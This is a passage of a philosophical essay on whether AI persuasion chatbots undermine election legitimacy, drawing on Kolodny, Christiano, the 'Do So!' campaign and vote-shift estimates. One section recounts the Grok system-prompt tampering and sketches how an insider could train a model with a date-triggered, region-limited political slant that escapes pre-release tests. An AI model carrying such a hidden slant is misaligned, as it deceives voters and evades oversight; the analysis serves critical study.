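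Szeidl and Szucs, in *The Political Economy of Alternative Realities*, model a strategy of this kind. A politician persuades voters that the intellectual elite is conspiring, and that its members attack her competence only because she disagrees with them about cultural values. Voters who believe this distrust the elite's criticism, even when it is accurate. In the model, low-quality politicians are the ones who spread the story. If the same were true of AI persuaders, they would help worse candidates more often, which could push an electorate below Estlund's threshold. However, a campaign that is behind has some incentive to avoid this strategy, because it needs its opponent's supporters to keep an open mind.

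### Does an AI persuader indoctrinate anyone?

A single conversation that shifts someone's opinion by ten points is not indoctrination in this sense. The shift suggests that the person was willing to consider an alternative. Many people who argued with an AI in the British experiments changed sides, and dogmatists would not have done so as easily. Nadia doesn't become dogmatic in any of her four conversations. If a colleague told her that Moss had never voted to close the maternity ward, she would probably check, and might change her vote.

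A longer campaign could be different. Suppose the chatbot talked to Nadia every week for a year, told her that newspapers denying its claims were paid by Moss, and said that nurses who read them were betraying their patients. This would be insulating content, and it might work even if most of what she heard about hospitals were true. A system that learns which messages keep voters loyal could start discrediting critics without anyone at the campaign planning it. Ranalli (2025), in *The Philosophy of Indoctrination*, counts technological systems among the sources of indoctrination.

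The persuasion experiments provide little evidence on whether AI makes people less willing to listen to the other side, because they mostly measured how strongly people agreed with a statement. A person can agree more strongly and still be just as willing to listen. A better test would give people the opposing case some weeks later and record whether they read it and whether it changed their views.

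### Conversations that correct false beliefs

AI persuasion might also make voters more competent. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their mind over three rounds of conversation. Their belief in the theory fell by 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false.

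Conspiracy believers are supposed to be among the most dogmatic people, so this result casts some doubt on the idea that they can't revise their beliefs. Perhaps nobody had answered their particular evidence before. The team later found that the effect depended on the model giving people facts and evidence.

But the same method can spread false beliefs. In 2026 Costello and other colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory. A version without its usual safeguards was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version had similar effects. A further conversation that corrected the new beliefs reversed the change. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

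Whether a persuader improves voters' judgement therefore depends heavily on its instructions, and telling it to be accurate may not be enough. Hale's persuader could correct every false rumour about Hale but none about Hale's opponent, Moss. Each voter would hold more true beliefs, but the electorate might make a worse choice, because the remaining errors would all count against Moss.

### Incompetent voters and legitimate governments

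Someone can accept that legitimacy requires competence, and that voters are incompetent, without concluding that representative democracy is illegitimate. Voters don't write laws, and the ministers, legislators and civil servants who do much of the work between an election and a policy may do it competently even if voters chose badly. Also, unlike a verdict, which the state enforces, an election only decides who will make the decisions that the state later enforces. If legitimacy concerns which coercive decisions may be enforced, the concept may not apply to elections.

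This is a good defence of the laws passed under Hale, but it defends Hale's own position less convincingly, since a president can order some things directly and Moss's supporters can still ask why Hale is the one giving the orders. Giavazzi takes the middle view that misinformation, propaganda and similar problems partly undermine democratic legitimacy.

A competence condition also seems to give officials a reason to take the vote away from people who don't meet it. Brennan wants to do this with an exam, rather like a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates. He grants for the sake of argument that reasonable people could object to any such exam. For example, Sally might know nothing about the candidates but sensibly vote as her clever, well-informed sister does, and she would fail the exam. Brennan thinks this injustice would be about as bad as that of voting-age laws, which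 exclude some able seventeen-year-olds, and less bad than enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries. He admits that a governing party might abuse the exam, and proposes trying it first in a single state with little corruption, such as New Hampshire.

*Finding the Epistocrats* argues that there is no way to identify competent voters. According to *Electoral Competence, Epistocracy, and Standpoint Epistemologies*, Brennan defines competence too narrowly, as knowledge of economics and political science, and so overlooks what disadvantaged people know. Estlund objects that unequal voting rights would permanently subject some people to the rule of others. Brennan replies that almost anyone could pass a competence test with enough effort. Landa and Pevnick (2019) doubt that Estlund's objection defends representative government as well as it defends direct democracy.

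Testing voters' competence would do little against an AI persuader. Nadia would pass an exam easily because she knows both candidates' hospital plans, and a thoroughly indoctrinated voter might get full marks. To find the indoctrinated, officials would have to test whether people were willing to reconsider their politics, and a governing party would be tempted to conclude that its opponents' supporters were not. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* rejects excluding voters because doing so can't guarantee a competent decision, and asks parties to offer sounder policies so that voters need less competence. On the same reasoning, if Hale's persuader makes people worse judges, officials should restrict the persuader rather than the voters.

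## Equal political power and control of the persuader

Any rule that restricts Hale's persuader has to account for who controls it. Suppose a foreign government had secretly run the same system, with the same messages and the same effect on Nadia. She would know just as much and decide just as independently, yet many people would object to Hale's victory more strongly. An account of legitimacy based only on voters' autonomy or competence can't easily explain why. Theories that ground democracy in political equality explain it better, because they also cover how much power each person has over the government and whether anyone has more than a fair share.

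### Equal, informed and autonomous influence

Niko Kolodny thinks democracy matters because it lets people live under a government without being anyone's inferiors. In *Rule Over None II* (2014), he denies that its value lies in giving people what they want, or in any kind of self-government. Officials have far more power than the people they govern, and he argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that citizens avoid inferiority if they have equal influence over how officials use that power. Giulia Bistagnino's *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence* (2025) quotes his condition that everyone under this power must have "as much opportunity as any other individual for informed, autonomous influence" over its use.

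An accurate count gives Nadia the same voting power as everyone else. But after the conversation about the maternity ward, she votes partly because of a falsehood. Her influence is equal in size but poorly informed, and if the persuader has manipulated her, it isn't fully autonomous either. Kolodny asks for autonomous influence even though he denies that self-government is the point of democracy, perhaps because a lack of autonomy changes whose influence it is. If Hale's campaign in effect decides how Nadia votes, her vote adds to the campaign's influence, giving it more than its share.

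Kolodny's condition concerns opportunity, so it doesn't fail whenever a voter believes something false. If Nadia could easily have looked up how Moss voted and didn't bother, she still had the opportunity. She lacked it if she couldn't check or had no reason to suspect that she should.

Kolodny uses a rule he calls Supersession to explain how equal influence makes the power of officials acceptable. If A controls B, and B has power over C, then C is subordinate to A and not to B. In a working democracy, the citizens together are A and the officials are B. Each citizen is C, but she also has an equal share in A, so nobody is her superior. If the owner of an AI persuader controls how the citizens vote, the same rule makes all of them subordinate to the owner, even if the votes are counted accurately. But the rule requires control, and an owner who moved 1% of voters in one close race has influenced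 the citizens without coming close to controlling them.

Besides the power to choose and remove officials, which Kolodny calls occupancy control, citizens also need some control over what officials do. According to Bistagnino, Kolodny thinks citizens have this control when candidates vary enough, voters choose by what they expect candidates to do, information is plentiful, and voters can form independent judgements. In the one-sided conversation, Nadia helps put Hale in office without knowing about the childcare cut, so she has no real say over it.

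Bistagnino objects that this picture leaves politicians too little room to change voters' minds. She follows the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, who describes representation as a continuing exchange in which citizens and representatives listen to each other and revise their views. A persuader that talks to every voter could support this exchange, but only if it passed what Nadia says about childcare back to Hale, who might then change the plan. Clogger uses her reply only to choose its next message.

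Other philosophers doubt that equal status requires equal power. In *Power and Equality* (2019), Daniel Viehoff argues that friends need equal power, but equal status requires only that any inequality in power have the right kind of social justification. *Democracy and Social Equality* argues from a series of cases that political and social inequality are only contingently connected. If either is right, it isn't enough to show that Hale's donors had more influence than Nadia.

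Kolodny allows that officials can rightly hold power without equal influence. Their office must serve reasons that are no more theirs than anyone else's, and must give them no more discretion than the office needs. Bistagnino says such authority would be morally defensible but not democratic. A critic who relies on Kolodny could therefore show that Hale's victory was undemocratic and still have to argue separately that Hale has no right to govern.

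### Who understands politics and who can pay to talk about it

Christiano also starts from political equality, but his principle concerns power directly. He holds that people should have equal shares of effective political power over their society, and that an inequality is defensible only if it gives the less powerful more power than they would otherwise have. If everyone were completely informed about the candidates, the policies and their own interests, he thinks equal votes and equal rights to speak, organise and stand for office would be enough. The Clogger election has all of these, but its voters are far from fully informed. Christiano compares a vote without understanding to a car whose owner doesn't know how to drive or where to go. The owner can do damage with it but can't reliably get anywhere.

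He therefore adds informational power, which is the ability both to understand politics and to spread information through campaigns, the media and algorithms. Understanding politics includes working out one's own interests and telling which politicians are really pursuing them.

Money mostly determines who can spread information. Christiano cites the usual view that the richest tenth of Americans by income provide most of the money for election campaigns, with a disproportionate share coming from the top 1%. On average, these people like redistribution less than poorer people do. So the people who pay for persuasion tend to want different things from many of the people they are trying to persuade, even if they sincerely believe that their policies are good for everyone. But a rich donor who grew up poor might pay for a persuader that defends Nadia's childcare subsidy.

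The ability to understand politics is unequal too. Lovett cites survey research on Americans in which rich citizens knew 1.59 times as much about politics as poor ones, and white citizens knew twice as much as Black citizens. Christiano explains such gaps with the economist Anthony Downs's idea that people gather information until a little more is no longer worth what it takes to get. Someone looking for an apartment stops when another viewing is unlikely to turn up anything better, and most people stop learning about politics early for the same reason.

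How far a person gets also depends on what Christiano calls free information, meaning what she picked up at school, at work or from friends for other reasons. It includes facts and also skills, such as knowing how to compare two sources that disagree.

### Employers and employees

Christiano illustrates the inequality with an imaginary society of employers and employees, who mostly talk to people in their own group. The employers include business owners, lawyers and other professionals. Their success depends on law and politics, so they learn about both at work and from friends who do similar jobs. The employees do simple work, follow orders and receive a steady wage, with no union and no say in running the firm. Their work teaches them almost nothing about politics, and their friends are in the same position, so they rely on television, social media and whatever catches their attention for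 political information. Their schools are also worse, because they live where property taxes raise less money.

The gap then grows by itself, because employers know enough to see what they are missing and where to look for it, while employees have less reason to think anything is missing. Employees have also had less practice at telling good sources from bad ones, so they are easier to sway with messages that merely grab attention or confirm what they already believe. Someone who has both the money to spread messages and the knowledge to resist them has a large advantage and can manipulate the rest.

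In Christiano's model, Employees lack a sense of how the political system connects to their interests. He is not suggesting that they are less intelligent or don't know when those interests are suffering. They can partly make up for what they don't understand by supporting a party that stands for people like them, but politicians respond more to voters who know something about policy. He offers the model as a description of broad tendencies and calls his whole argument "extremely speculative".

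There is some evidence for the claim about work. Christiano cites findings that union members know more about economic and workplace issues than other people in the same jobs. Politicians usually respond more to the rich than to everyone else, but not in districts where many people belong to unions. These findings don't show that Employees are easier for an AI to persuade. Lovett also reports that the most knowledgeable citizens are the most inclined to distort evidence in favour of their own side. It might be very hard for Hale's persuader to win over an Employer who opposes its side, but very easy to keep the support of one who already agrees.

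Chatbots could also narrow the gap. If the night cleaner can get a clear answer about Hale's hospital plan in thirty seconds, information takes her less time and effort to get, and by Downs's reasoning she should gather more of it. A good assistant could do for her what well-informed colleagues do for the lawyer. Christiano, whose article appeared before ChatGPT, acknowledged that algorithms could help people deal with new information by showing them contrary views. But the cleaner would depend heavily on the assistant and would find it hard to notice if its answers favoured one side.

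### When only one campaign has a persuader

Suppose Hale's persuader was funded by wealthy donors who want the childcare cut. Both parts of Christiano's worry then apply, because the donors want something Nadia doesn't and can reach her far more easily than she can find out about them. If a nurses' union had paid for the same system out of small monthly dues, the conversations might be identical, but Hale's victory would owe much less to unequal power. To judge the election by equality, we therefore need the campaign's accounts as well as its transcripts.

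Hale's campaign still has less power than it first appears, because it can use the persuader only for Hale and could not have decided to make Moss president. The donors are a little freer, since they could have approached either candidate, but they needed one who would accept their terms, and they could not know that the persuader would work. Moss's campaign was also free to buy its own persuader. If it had the money and chose not to, Moss's supporters can hardly complain that they lacked an equal opportunity to persuade.

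Their complaint is stronger if only one campaign could get the system at all. An AI company might sell it to Hale and refuse Moss, or the governing party might use a state contract to reserve it for its own candidate. The two campaigns would then have the same legal rights but not the same opportunity, and the difference would have nothing to do with how many people supported each of them.

### When both campaigns have equally good systems

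Fung and Lessig expected the other side to buy its own persuader, and equally effective persuaders might cancel each other out. If Hale's persuader gets 200,000 of Moss's voters to switch and Moss's gets 200,000 of Hale's to switch, the result is the same as it would have been without either. Moss's supporters then have no grounds to complain that a persuader decided the election.

However, equally good persuaders can have unequal effects. Suppose that Moss would have won by 5.1 million votes to 4.9 million if neither campaign had a persuader. Most of Moss's supporters are Employees and most of Hale's are Employers. The Employees are less able to judge what they hear, so although the two campaigns' systems are equally good, 5% of Moss's voters switch to Hale while only 1% of Hale's voters switch to Moss. Hale gains 255,000 votes and loses 49,000, and so wins by about 5.11 million to 4.89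 million, which is the 51 to 49 result of the Clogger election. The percentages are invented, but any large difference in how well the two groups resist persuasion would have the same kind of effect.

Donors can also have more influence than everybody else even when the candidates are equal. If rich people pay for both persuaders, the two systems might never mention a wealth tax, even if most voters would support one. Christiano therefore wants to strengthen the voters as well as the weaker campaign. He proposes better schools in poor neighbourhoods, and stronger unions or a say for workers in running their workplaces, because people would gain political knowledge there by using it. He also mentions a proposal to give citizens vouchers that they can spend only on associations that represent their interests.

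Suppose that voters are equally vulnerable and everyone contributes the same amount of money, but both persuaders lie. The cleaner and the lawyer believe the same number of false things about Hale and Moss. Nobody has more power than anyone else, and the winner would have won anyway, but the voters are in a poor position to choose a president. Read literally, Kolodny's requirement of "as much opportunity as any other individual" would be met even if nobody had any opportunity for informed influence. But Bistagnino reports that Kolodny also wants the people to have real influence over officials, so Kolodny can object that equal ignorance has left them too little.

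Lovett uses a similar case to argue that equality can't be the whole explanation. If almost nobody knew anything about the candidates, knowledge would be equal, but something would still be wrong with the democracy. The same is true if everyone reasons equally badly. Kolodny's reply depends on the words "informed" and "autonomous", and Lovett could respond that a lack of information and autonomy, rather than inequality, explains what is wrong. Equal access to persuaders can therefore remove the objection that one side had an unfair advantage in Hale's victory, but not the objection that voters on both sides acted on lies.

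The accidental drug in the water is another case that equality explains badly. Philip Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) describes Kolodny's ideal as involving "having no other individual as master." A leaking factory is not a master in this sense, and a persuader that ran without any person directing it might not be one either. Equality is more useful when some person or group directs the persuader and benefits from it.

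### When a foreign state controls it

A foreign government can't vote, stand for office or lose the next election. Under Christiano's principle, people should have equal power over the society they live in. Foreign officials live elsewhere, so they should have no power over that society's elections. If they secretly persuade 100,001 voters to switch to Hale, they have far too much power even if every message is true. This explains why the foreign case seems worse than the domestic one even when the voters are in the same state of mind.

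The foreign state may have a real interest in the result. Suppose Hale's opponent plans to dam a river that flows into a neighbouring country. The neighbour could reasonably publish its objections, and voters who read them might be better informed. They would also know whose objections they were reading and could allow for the neighbour's interest. Voters lose that protection when the neighbour persuades them secretly, because a voter who thinks she is hearing from local farmers has no reason to wonder what the neighbour wants.

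Two equally good foreign persuaders would not make the election fair. If one neighbour worked for Hale and another for Moss, the candidates would be on equal terms, but the citizens would have less say in choosing between them. Giving the weaker side the same tool, the usual remedy for inequality between campaigns, would therefore not solve the problem.

Hale might know nothing about the ministry's messages. That matters for whether anyone should punish Hale, but on an egalitarian view it matters much less for whether the victory gives Hale authority. Moss's supporters agreed to accept defeat by their fellow citizens but not by a foreign ministry. Still, they would have to show that the messages swayed enough voters to change the result, since a failed attempt gives the foreign state no power over it.

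### When the company behind the chatbot controls it

A company doesn't have to find voters who already use its chatbot. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that Elon Musk, the company's South African-born head, had promoted. Many of Grok's answers were public replies on the social network X, so people quickly compared them and journalists wrote about them. xAI then announced that somebody had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user types anything, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish the prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

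The change was crude and probably persuaded few of the people who had asked about baseball. But it showed that someone inside a company could alter what a widely used chatbot told people about politics without the company deciding to. An executive, a few employees, or an outsider who bribed or threatened them could try something similar before an election. They might choose a subtler instruction, such as telling the chatbot to mention Hale's hospital plan whenever someone asked about waiting times.

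Outsiders sometimes extract a chatbot's instructions, and Grok's are now public, so a slant in the prompt might be discovered. A slant in the model itself would be harder to find. Chatbots' instructions usually include the current date, so an insider with access to training could teach a model to be even-handed until the month before the election and then to favour Hale. Tests before the release would find nothing, because the model would not yet have given any biased answers. The insider could also limit the slant to users in a few closely divided regions, so that most people who checked would get balanced answers.

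Nobody knows how many votes this would change. The field experiment on stealth persuasion suggests it would change few, except perhaps among voters who were already asking about the candidates. Someone who has confided in an assistant for years may trust it more than the experiment's participants trusted theirs, but she may also notice sooner if its behavior changes.

The company could also influence the election without persuading anybody. Christiano mentions digital gerrymandering, which means prompting people with particular characteristics to vote. Suppose the assistant sends a polite and accurate reminder on polling day, but only to users who seem likely to support Hale. It has not deceived or manipulated Nadia on any of the five accounts, and the people it reminds make their own choice. But the company has given one side's supporters help that it withheld from the other side's, and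 equality explains what is wrong with that better than autonomy or competence does.

Unlike Hale's campaign, the company could have favoured either candidate, and it could do so again at the next election. It comes closer than the other three holders to A's position in Kolodny's rule. Republicans such as Pettit, who oppose unchecked power over people, would object even if the company never used its power, because citizens would be relying on its goodwill. A change of ownership could also transfer the company's power and its users' trust to someone else overnight.

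In *Replies*, a response to critics of his book, Kolodny considers social structures that leave some people inferior. He suggests two natural remedies: giving people equal influence over the structures, or changing the structures so that nobody gets greater power from them. For chatbots, the first might mean letting citizens help decide how assistants answer political questions, and the second might mean outside inspections that make secret changes impossible. Competition would also help, but if one insider slanted the assistant that a third of voters used, honest rivals would protect only the voters who compared its answers with theirs.

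### Money and newspapers

Rich donors and press owners had unequal influence over elections long before chatbots, and most people don't conclude that the winners had no right to govern. An egalitarian could reply that the old inequality was wrong too. That reply is awkward in the United States because, according to The New Rambler's *An Egalitarian Approach to Campaign Finance Reform*, the Supreme Court accepts only preventing corruption as a compelling reason to restrict election-related speech. But the legal scholar Richard Hasen argues in *Plutocrats United* that some limits on campaign money are constitutional as a way to promote political equality. Someone who agrees with Hasen can object to unequal control of AI persuaders for the same reason they object to unequal campaign money.

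But an inequality can be worth limiting without making an election illegitimate. Christiano argues that people have a right to participate as equals and that present conditions undermine it. He proposes changes to schools, unions and campaign finance, but doesn't say that governments elected under these conditions lack authority. Hale's persuader can affect the election's legitimacy more seriously than Hale's advertising budget only if it differs from advertising in a way that matters to equality.

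The difference people usually mention between AI persuasion and earlier campaigning is scale. Christiano thinks the volume of data, the precision of targeting and the speed of adjustment distinguish algorithmic communication. He doubts that opacity or surveillance is new, because voters never knew how consultants designed advertisements, and canvassers have always kept notes on whom to visit again. Scale matters to equality because it weakens a limit on what money can do. A rich campaign could buy more advertisements, but it still needed willing canvassers, and a candidate with popular support found them more easily. An AI persuader needs no volunteers, which could also help a poor campaign if the system were cheap enough, so scale increases inequality only while access is unequal.

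Moss can answer a hostile newspaper but not a claim made in Nadia's private conversation, so Moss's legal freedom to reply is much less useful in practice. If Hale's campaign had to publish its conversations, the persuader would resemble an expensive and unusually effective advertising campaign, and the comparison with money would be fair. Christiano suggests a related remedy for online platforms, which would have to ensure that some diversity of opinion reached each user. It is modelled on the Fairness Doctrine that American broadcasters had to follow until the late 1980s.

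A publication requirement would be harder to enforce against a foreign state, which would deny having a persuader, or against an insider who had hidden a slant from the company. Newspaper readers generally know which way their paper leans and can pick up another one. If a voter's AI assistant changed its answers for a few weeks in October, the voter would have nothing to compare them with unless someone had been asking the same questions all year and saving the replies.

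## Small effects on many voters and the margin of victory

An AI persuader might have little effect on each voter it talks to and still decide an election. Suppose it makes each of Moss's supporters slightly more likely to vote for Hale. Nearly all of them will vote as they would have anyway, and few will have lost much autonomy or competence, so it is hard to find an individual voter with a serious complaint. Pham and colleagues argue that the electorate can still have one. In their view, an election is legitimate only if nobody has manipulated the citizenry as a whole, and a campaign can do this while barely reducing anyone's autonomy.

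### The "Do So!" campaign

Pham and colleagues' main example is the 2010 general election in Trinidad and Tobago, where Afro-Trinidadians tend to support the People's National Movement (PNM) and Indo-Trinidadians the United National Congress (UNC). When the PNM prime minister, Patrick Manning, came canvassing, a pensioner named Percy Villafana crossed his arms and refused to let Manning onto his property. The gesture caught on under the slogan "Do So!", and a British consultancy promoted it with graffiti, billboards and music videos that seemed to come from young people. Pham and colleagues attribute this work to Cambridge Analytica, the firm that became notorious in 2018 for its political use of Facebook data, but the consultancy was its parent company, SCL.

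Alexander Nix, who worked on SCL's election campaigns and later ran Cambridge Analytica, described the plan in a recorded sales presentation. SCL would encourage all young people not to vote, expecting young Indo-Trinidadians to obey their parents and vote anyway. Nix claimed that this produced a turnout gap of about 40% among people aged 18 to 35 and "swung the election by about 6%".

The only source for those two figures is Nix, who was trying to impress customers. The evidence for SCL's involvement is better. Delić and Bassant's *Ex-FIFA Executive Jack Warner Financed “Election Engineering” Campaign in Trinidad* describes emails from the lawyer of Jack Warner, a UNC politician and FIFA vice-president. The lawyer sent SCL a list of marginal constituencies and arranged payments of $62,000 to the firm and $15,000 to license the campaign. The journalists also obtained a polling report in which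 SCL told the UNC that the campaign focused on Afro-Trinidadian voters. Sven Hughes, SCL's former head of elections, denies that the campaign targeted anyone by race and says that he devised it without Nix, to help voters stand up to Manning. Nix said publicly that the campaign was a protest against corruption and that his firm had never suppressed votes.

The UNC called the stories untrue. Trinidad's police closed their investigation in May 2020, largely because they could not interview the whistleblower Christopher Wylie, according to Wired868's *AG* (2020). That same year, the British government barred Nix from running companies for seven years for offering "shady political services", including voter disengagement campaigns, according to Scott's *Trump, Cummings and Cambridge Analytica* (2020). The ban is evidence of the services Nix sold, but not that they worked.

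The result casts doubt on Nix's boast. He called the election very close, but the official figures in IFES's *Election for Trinidad and Tobago House of Representatives* give the UNC-led coalition 432,026 votes and the PNM 285,354, or 59.8% to 39.5%. If 6% of all voters had moved back to the PNM, the coalition would still have led by about eight points. The PNM's defeat also has more ordinary explanations. Global Voices (2010) reported that the opposition vote had split in 2007 and that public anger at Manning's government had grown since then. The two main opposition parties together won about 52.6% of the vote in 2007 but only 15 of the 41 seats, and in 2010 they ran together. Turnout also rose by nearly four points, though it could have fallen among young Afro-Trinidadians. The PNM's share of the vote fell by 6.3 points from 2007 to 2010, so Nix may have claimed credit for the whole fall.

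The national totals don't fully settle whether the campaign changed the result, because the coalition won 29 seats and would have lost its majority if nine had gone the other way. A campaign in marginal constituencies could in principle have decided those nine. But nobody has shown that it did, and the same side might have won anyway in this, the most famous case of an electorate manipulated out of its choice.

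### Manipulating a group

Pham and colleagues apply Klenk's indifference account of manipulation to groups. They call the manipulation emergent if it is also more than the sum of individual manipulations, could have worked through many different combinations of people, and uses powers that only groups have, such as the power to form a movement.

In stochastic manipulation, the manipulator contacts many people and expects to change the behaviour of only a few, which is enough. It works better if people are already inclined to agree with the message. "Do So!" fits this description because SCL did not need any particular person to stay at home, and the campaign told young people who were already fed up with politicians that they were right to be.

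In fragmented manipulation, a central group with a hidden agenda produces a message that reaches people through sources close to them and appears to come from a genuine movement. SCL explained in a sales document, quoted in TechNewsTT's *AG's Statement on Cambridge Analytica in TT*, that its client could adopt policies related to the graffiti and take credit for listening to a "united youth". The party would have been responding to demands its own consultants had arranged to have painted on walls. Russia's Internet Research Agency did something similar in the United States in 2016, running fake social media groups for opposing causes, from "Blacktivist" to "Stop All Immigrants". About 126 million people saw its material on Facebook, but as Pham and colleagues say, merely seeing it did not make them incapable of thinking.

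An AI persuader's influence could be stochastic even though it talks to people individually. If a conversation makes Nadia 2% more likely to vote for Hale, the campaign can't know whether it has changed her vote, and it doesn't matter to the campaign which 100,001 voters it wins over. The influence could also be fragmented, if Clogger filled her social media groups with invented neighbours who supported Hale.

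### Whether a group can endorse its own decision

According to Pham and colleagues, "Do So!" was wrong because the young voters as a group could not have endorsed their decision, even if each abstainer could. They borrow the philosopher John Christman's test of autonomy, by which a choice is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after adequate reflection and could fit it into an acceptable story of her life. To show how a group could fail this test, they imagine an assembly whose members all want to build a clinic. Vague rumours of free-riders lead each member to doubt that the others will contribute, so they vote the clinic down, although each of them acts reasonably.

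This example is convincing, but it depends on what individuals would think if they knew more. Each member would be dismayed to learn that everyone else had been willing to pay. "Do So!" is a harder case. Suppose a young Afro-Trinidadian who stayed home because he was sick of politicians learns that consultants for the UNC spread the slogan because they expected people like him to abstain and the children of UNC supporters to vote. He may feel used and wish he had voted. In that case he can't endorse his own abstention, and ordinary manipulation of individuals explains what went wrong. If he shrugs and says that all politicians are crooks, and the other abstainers say the same, it is unclear who in the group is alienated.

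A third possibility suits Pham and colleagues better. The young man might say that he doesn't regret staying at home, because his single vote would have changed nothing, but that he is sorry 20,000 others like him did the same, because it weakened the party that looked after his neighbourhood. Everyone in the group could think this, standing by their own decision while regretting the result. But the same thing can happen in any election with low turnout, and few people think that apathy alone takes away a winner's right to govern. So the consultants' contribution must matter too, and it seems to be objectionable because they hid who was behind the message.

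The answer also depends on which group we consider. Young Trinidadians as a whole had no common interest in the result, because many were Indo-Trinidadians, whose party won. Young Afro-Trinidadians had a clearer common interest. In the Clogger election, the electorate split 51 to 49, and it is hard to say what such a divided group would endorse on reflection.

Stochastic manipulation is also a poor guide to legitimacy by itself. Nearly every television advertisement reaches many people in the hope of changing a few, and it usually flatters what they already think. Hidden sponsorship separates "Do So!" from ordinary campaigning better, because people would have discounted a call not to vote if they had known that it came from one of the parties. (Hughes did print the crossed arms on the coalition's yellow, so some people may have guessed.)

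Despite these objections, a campaign can still seriously damage an election while having very little effect on each voter, just as a company can steal a fortune by taking a penny from every account. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) defend the related view that objections to AI-driven manipulation are stronger when they concern social structures than individual interactions. But the stolen pennies add up to a definite sum, whereas small changes in the probability of each vote may or may not change who wins.

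### Must manipulation have changed the winner?

If Nix told the truth about SCL's methods but exaggerated their effect, the coalition benefited from a covert campaign to keep its opponents' supporters at home, but would have won without it. Under an outcome test, manipulation makes an election illegitimate only if it changes the winner, so the coalition governed legitimately. Under a process test, enough manipulation makes an election illegitimate whoever would have won, so the coalition may have governed illegitimately. Pham and colleagues seem to favour a process test when they write that the mere presence of emergent manipulation threatens legitimacy. But they also stress that Trinidad's politics is so evenly balanced that small changes can be decisive, which would matter most under an outcome test.

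How people treat cheating elsewhere favours the process test. A student caught copying in an exam fails, even if she knew the answers. A better comparison is a jury in which someone has bribed one juror to convict. Even if all twelve would have convicted on the evidence, most people would want a new trial, because a verdict gets its authority from jurors weighing the evidence, and the bribed juror didn't do that. Moss's supporters could similarly say that they agreed to accept the result of a certain kind of contest, and that this election wasn't that kind.

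However, taking the exam pass from the student hurts only the student, while taking the presidency from Hale also discards the choice of millions of people who did nothing wrong. A strict process test would also invite sabotage, since Moss's allies could secretly run a persuader for Hale, have it tell a few thousand lies and then expose it. Unlike a jury, an electorate of ten million always includes some manipulated voters, so the process test needs a threshold. The most natural threshold is enough manipulation to affect the result, which brings back much of the outcome test.

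The outcome test is harder to apply when there is more than one manipulator. Suppose Hale's donors and a foreign ministry each secretly switched 80,000 voters from Moss to Hale. If only one of them had done this, Hale would still have won by 5.02 million to 4.98 million. If neither had, Moss would have won by 5.06 million to 4.94 million. Neither manipulator changed the winner alone, so the test has to cover their combined effect.

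A test of whether manipulation changed the result must also specify whether to count manipulation on the losing side. If Hale's persuader had switched 120,000 voters to Hale and Moss's had switched 60,000 to Moss, removing only Hale's persuader would make Moss president, but removing both would leave Hale ahead by 5.04 million to 4.96 million. Removing both seems right, since Moss's supporters can hardly complain about manipulation while keeping the votes it won them. But then Hale's authority can depend on how much Moss's side cheated.

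### Counting the votes a persuader could switch

Reversing Hale's victory would take 100,001 switched votes. Keeping a Moss supporter at home, as SCL meant to do with PNM supporters, has half the effect of switching one, because it takes a vote from Moss without giving one to Hale. Hale's campaign would have needed to keep 200,001 Moss supporters at home to change the result.

About half of the ten million voters would have started on Moss's side, so a rough estimate of the number of switches is

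$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5 \times \text{share reached} \times \text{effect},$$

where the effect is the proportion of those reached who change their vote.

Velez and colleagues estimated that stealth persuasion shifted an imaginary vote on basic income by 1 percentage point. If Hale's campaign secretly controlled the assistant that every voter used, an effect of that size would gain it 50,000 votes, half of what it needed. The estimate already allows for the 40% of people who never encountered the message, so the 50,000 votes depend on every voter using the slanted assistant, but not on every voter seeing its message. If a third of voters used it, the campaign would gain about 17,000 votes.

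A single open conversation had an effect of 21 points. If Hale's persuader had such a conversation with a tenth of Moss's supporters, it would switch 105,000 of them, barely enough to reverse the result. That would require getting half a million people who oppose Hale to have a long conversation with Hale's chatbot.

The experiments with candidates suggest much smaller effects. The pro-Harris chatbot shifted likely Trump voters' average ratings by 3.9 points, which does not mean that 3.9% of them changed their votes. If 3.9% of those reached did switch, a persuader that reached a tenth of Moss's supporters would gain 19,500 votes. It would have to reach just over half of them to gain 100,000. On the same assumption, an effect of about ten points, which was typical in Canada and Poland, would require reaching a fifth of them.

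| Effect used | Moss supporters reached | Votes switched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point, stealth persuasion on a policy | All | 50,000 |
| 21 points, one open conversation on a policy | One in ten | 105,000 |
| 3.9 points, one open conversation on US candidates | One in ten | 19,500 |
| 10 points, one open conversation on Canadian or Polish candidates | One in ten | 50,000 |
| 1.3 points, the US effect after a month | All | 65,000 |

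The 21-point figure almost certainly overstates what a real campaign could do, since few people have firm opinions about basic income and the participants answered before anyone could argue back. Velez and colleagues cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's review of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact has minimal persuasive effects in general elections. The figure may also be inflated because Velez and colleagues counted neutral answers as votes against basic income, so a person who moved from neutral to mildly in favour counted as a switched vote. A Moss supporter who became neutral about both candidates might stay at home, which would add half as much to Hale's margin as a switched vote.

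Far fewer switched votes would reverse a closer election. If Hale had won by 50.1% to 49.9%, 10,001 switches would have reversed the result, and every row of the table exceeds that. Where seats decide the winner, as in Trinidad, a campaign could also concentrate on a few constituencies. Velez and colleagues warn that even effects as small as their stealth result could matter in a close election.

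### Why the true number is hard to find

The outcome test depends on what this persuader did, and these calculations show only what a persuader might do. Even for stealth persuasion under controlled conditions, the uncertainty is larger than the margin. The 95% confidence interval around the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, which across five million Moss supporters means anything from a loss of 80,000 votes for Hale to a gain of 185,000. The interval is based on 2,566 people. Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, narrowing the interval to half a point either way would take roughly 75,000 people.

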